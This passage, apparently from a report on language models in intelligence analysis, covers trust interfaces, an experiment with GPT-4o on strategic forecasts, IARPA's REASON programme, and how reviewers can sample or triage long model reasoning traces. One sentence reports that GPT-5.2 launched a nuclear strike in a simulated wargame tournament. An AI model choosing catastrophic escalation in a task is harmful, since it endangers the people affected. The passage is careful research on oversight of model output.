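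Scenario analysis is mostly verbal, so the result for verbal puzzles is the more relevant one. Its relevance is still limited because those puzzles, such as tracking objects that people swap, include every necessary fact. The benefit also seemed to be concentrated among people who enjoy effortful thinking, though this may describe most analysts.

Lower trust doesn't always change behaviour. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used an interface that matched each claim in a model's answer to evidence in research papers. They reported trusting the model less than they did with an ordinary interface, but relied on its text about as much. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) reviews many such tools and argues for evaluating readability, preference, correctness and trust separately. An organisation choosing how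 to display port trees should therefore test how many planted errors its analysts find with each format, and give little weight to which format they prefer.

### When the model shapes the analysis first

A reviewer who has an independent view of the problem can challenge a trace more easily. Some people in the intelligence profession worry that analysts will lose that independence. A model may suggest how to frame a question and which explanations to consider before the analyst has thought about either. Analysts may give its confident prose too much weight, especially near a deadline, and those who consult similar models may converge on the same mainstream view. Junior analysts may also lose the chance to learn how to judge evidence by arguing with mentors. Labelling the model's contributions and saving the prompts would show who wrote what, but not what the analyst would have thought without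 the model.

An experiment can test whether a model improves people's judgment by giving the model to only some participants. *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* reports an experiment with 348 people who had been responsible for business strategy in their jobs. They watched pitches for two crowdfunded products, a water-filter bottle and a charging device for power sockets, listed the pros and cons of each, and predicted which would do better. The bottle had succeeded and the charger had failed. Some participants had a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and some had only three minutes per product.

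| Measure | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Categories considered, no time limit | 4.1 | 9.4 |
| Points per category, no time limit | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Chose the bottle, no time limit | 62% | 66% |
| Chose the bottle, with a time limit | 54% | 65% |

The model changed how people saw the problem. Without a time limit, the share of their points about matters less visible to a customer, such as costs and competitors, rose from 17% to 42%. They also felt more overloaded with information and felt less ownership of their lists. Neither change in accuracy was statistically significant.

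The model may still have affected foresight. Across the timed and untimed groups combined, 65% of participants chose correctly with the model and 58% without it. The margin of error on that gap is about 10 points, so the true effect could be anything from a slight loss to a substantial gain. Everyone also judged the same pair of products, so the experiment was in effect one forecasting question asked 348 times. If the points GPT-4o raised happened to favour the bottle, the model would look useful whether or not broader lists help in general.

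The experiment leaves the worry about convergence largely untested. The lists people made with the model were further from the average list, which appears to contradict the worry, but longer lists tend to be further from the average simply because they contain more. Breadth and similarity to the average had a correlation of −0.80.

#### The case for adoption

Supporters of using language models think analysts spend too much time describing the present. In *LLMs to Fill the Void*, an undergraduate policy memo, Bokhari partly blames this for the failure of US agencies to foresee events such as the 1979 Iranian revolution. Bokhari proposes that models do much of the drafting so that analysts can concentrate on forecasting, with people reviewing the models' work at every stage. The memo also cites work by Schoenegger, Tetlock and colleagues in which models improved people's performance on predictive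 tasks.

This plan is reasonable if reviewing a draft takes much less time than writing one and catches most of the flaws that matter. Bokhari doesn't estimate the time, and the experiments with planted flaws give reason to doubt that review catches most of them.

REASON, a research programme of the US government's Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), reverses the roles, so that the analyst writes the draft and software comments on it. IARPA's *REASON Proposers' Day* (2022) describes the aim as using AI "not to do the analysis but to help analysts do it even better". According to Cooper's *IARPA Army Issue BAA on Intelligence Analysis Report Program* (2023), the software should automatically write comments that suggest further evidence and identify strengths and weaknesses in the draft's reasoning.

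IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* gives the example of "Curveball", the source who fabricated claims about mobile biological weapons facilities in Iraq. Analysts discounted or ignored contrary evidence, which REASON should bring to their attention. But software can only point to evidence it has access to, and word of Curveball's fabrications never reached policymakers.

A model that comments on an analyst's draft has an advantage over one that writes the draft, because the analyst has to form a view before seeing the model's. This approach is also easy to evaluate, because each report can be compared before and after the comments. No published evaluation appears to have made that comparison. A good one would count the sound judgments that comments spoiled as well as the errors they fixed, because Chang and Geng found that criticism often led models to abandon correct answers.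 It might affect people the same way.

### How much a person can read

Payne's tournament produced 780,000 words of model reasoning. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 52 hours to read them once, without checking any sources or calculations. Ordinary scenario work can reach a similar scale. If a port trace runs to 1,500 words, reading 100 reruns takes 10 hours, although a reviewer needs only the final figure from most of them.

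Reviewers therefore need ways to read less. The tournament's 329 turns, which averaged about 2,400 words each, can be used to estimate how much reading each shortcut would save and what reviewers would miss.

Reading a random sample of 33 turns takes about five hours. The reader will almost certainly see a fault that occurs on a fifth of all turns, but has a 73% chance of missing one that occurs on only three. Any particular turn has a 90% chance of being left out of the sample, including the last turn of the mining-rights game, when GPT-5.2 launched its nuclear strike. A reviewer should therefore select the decisive turns by hand and sample the rest.

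In triage by a model judge, the model reads every turn and a person reads only those it flags. Suppose 20 turns contain a serious flaw, and the judge misses a quarter of those and wrongly flags a fifth of the sound turns. It flags 77 turns, which take about 12 hours to read, and leaves five flawed turns unread. Those five are unlikely to be a random selection, because when Park and colleagues gave models the same error-finding task as people, the models also detected missing premises much less reliably than contradictions or inventions. Checking 25 of the unflagged turns takes another four hours and has only about a 40% chance of finding any of the five.

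**Reviewing only key assumptions** lets experts spend their time on what could change the conclusion. In the port case, a labour lawyer could skip the prose and check the contract, the law on court orders and the length of past strikes. But someone has to identify the key assumptions first, and readers disagree about what matters. When Lim and colleagues asked participants which step led most directly to the answer, agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the formats, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

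*LLM Forensic Evaluation*, by Nias, Aryal and colleagues, reports a similar finding from 240 model responses to scenarios such as whether to engage an approaching ship. Raters' agreement on how clearly a response showed its assumptions, sources or reasoning was only 0.13. Two reviewers could easily list different key assumptions for the same port analysis, so it is worth having both lists. Reviewers who list assumptions can also miss errors in how the assumptions combine, such as the wrong total in the port tree.

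None of the experiments on traces and displays studied professional analysts reviewing scenario analyses, so an organisation would have to test whether its own audit trails are worth the time it takes to read them. It could mix sound scenario trees with trees containing planted flaws, show half its reviewers only the conclusions and the other half the full trail, and compare how often each group accepts the flawed trees. To reliably detect a difference of 10 percentage points, it would need about 400 judgments of flawed trees in each group, roughly four times as many as Palod and colleagues collected for wrong answers.
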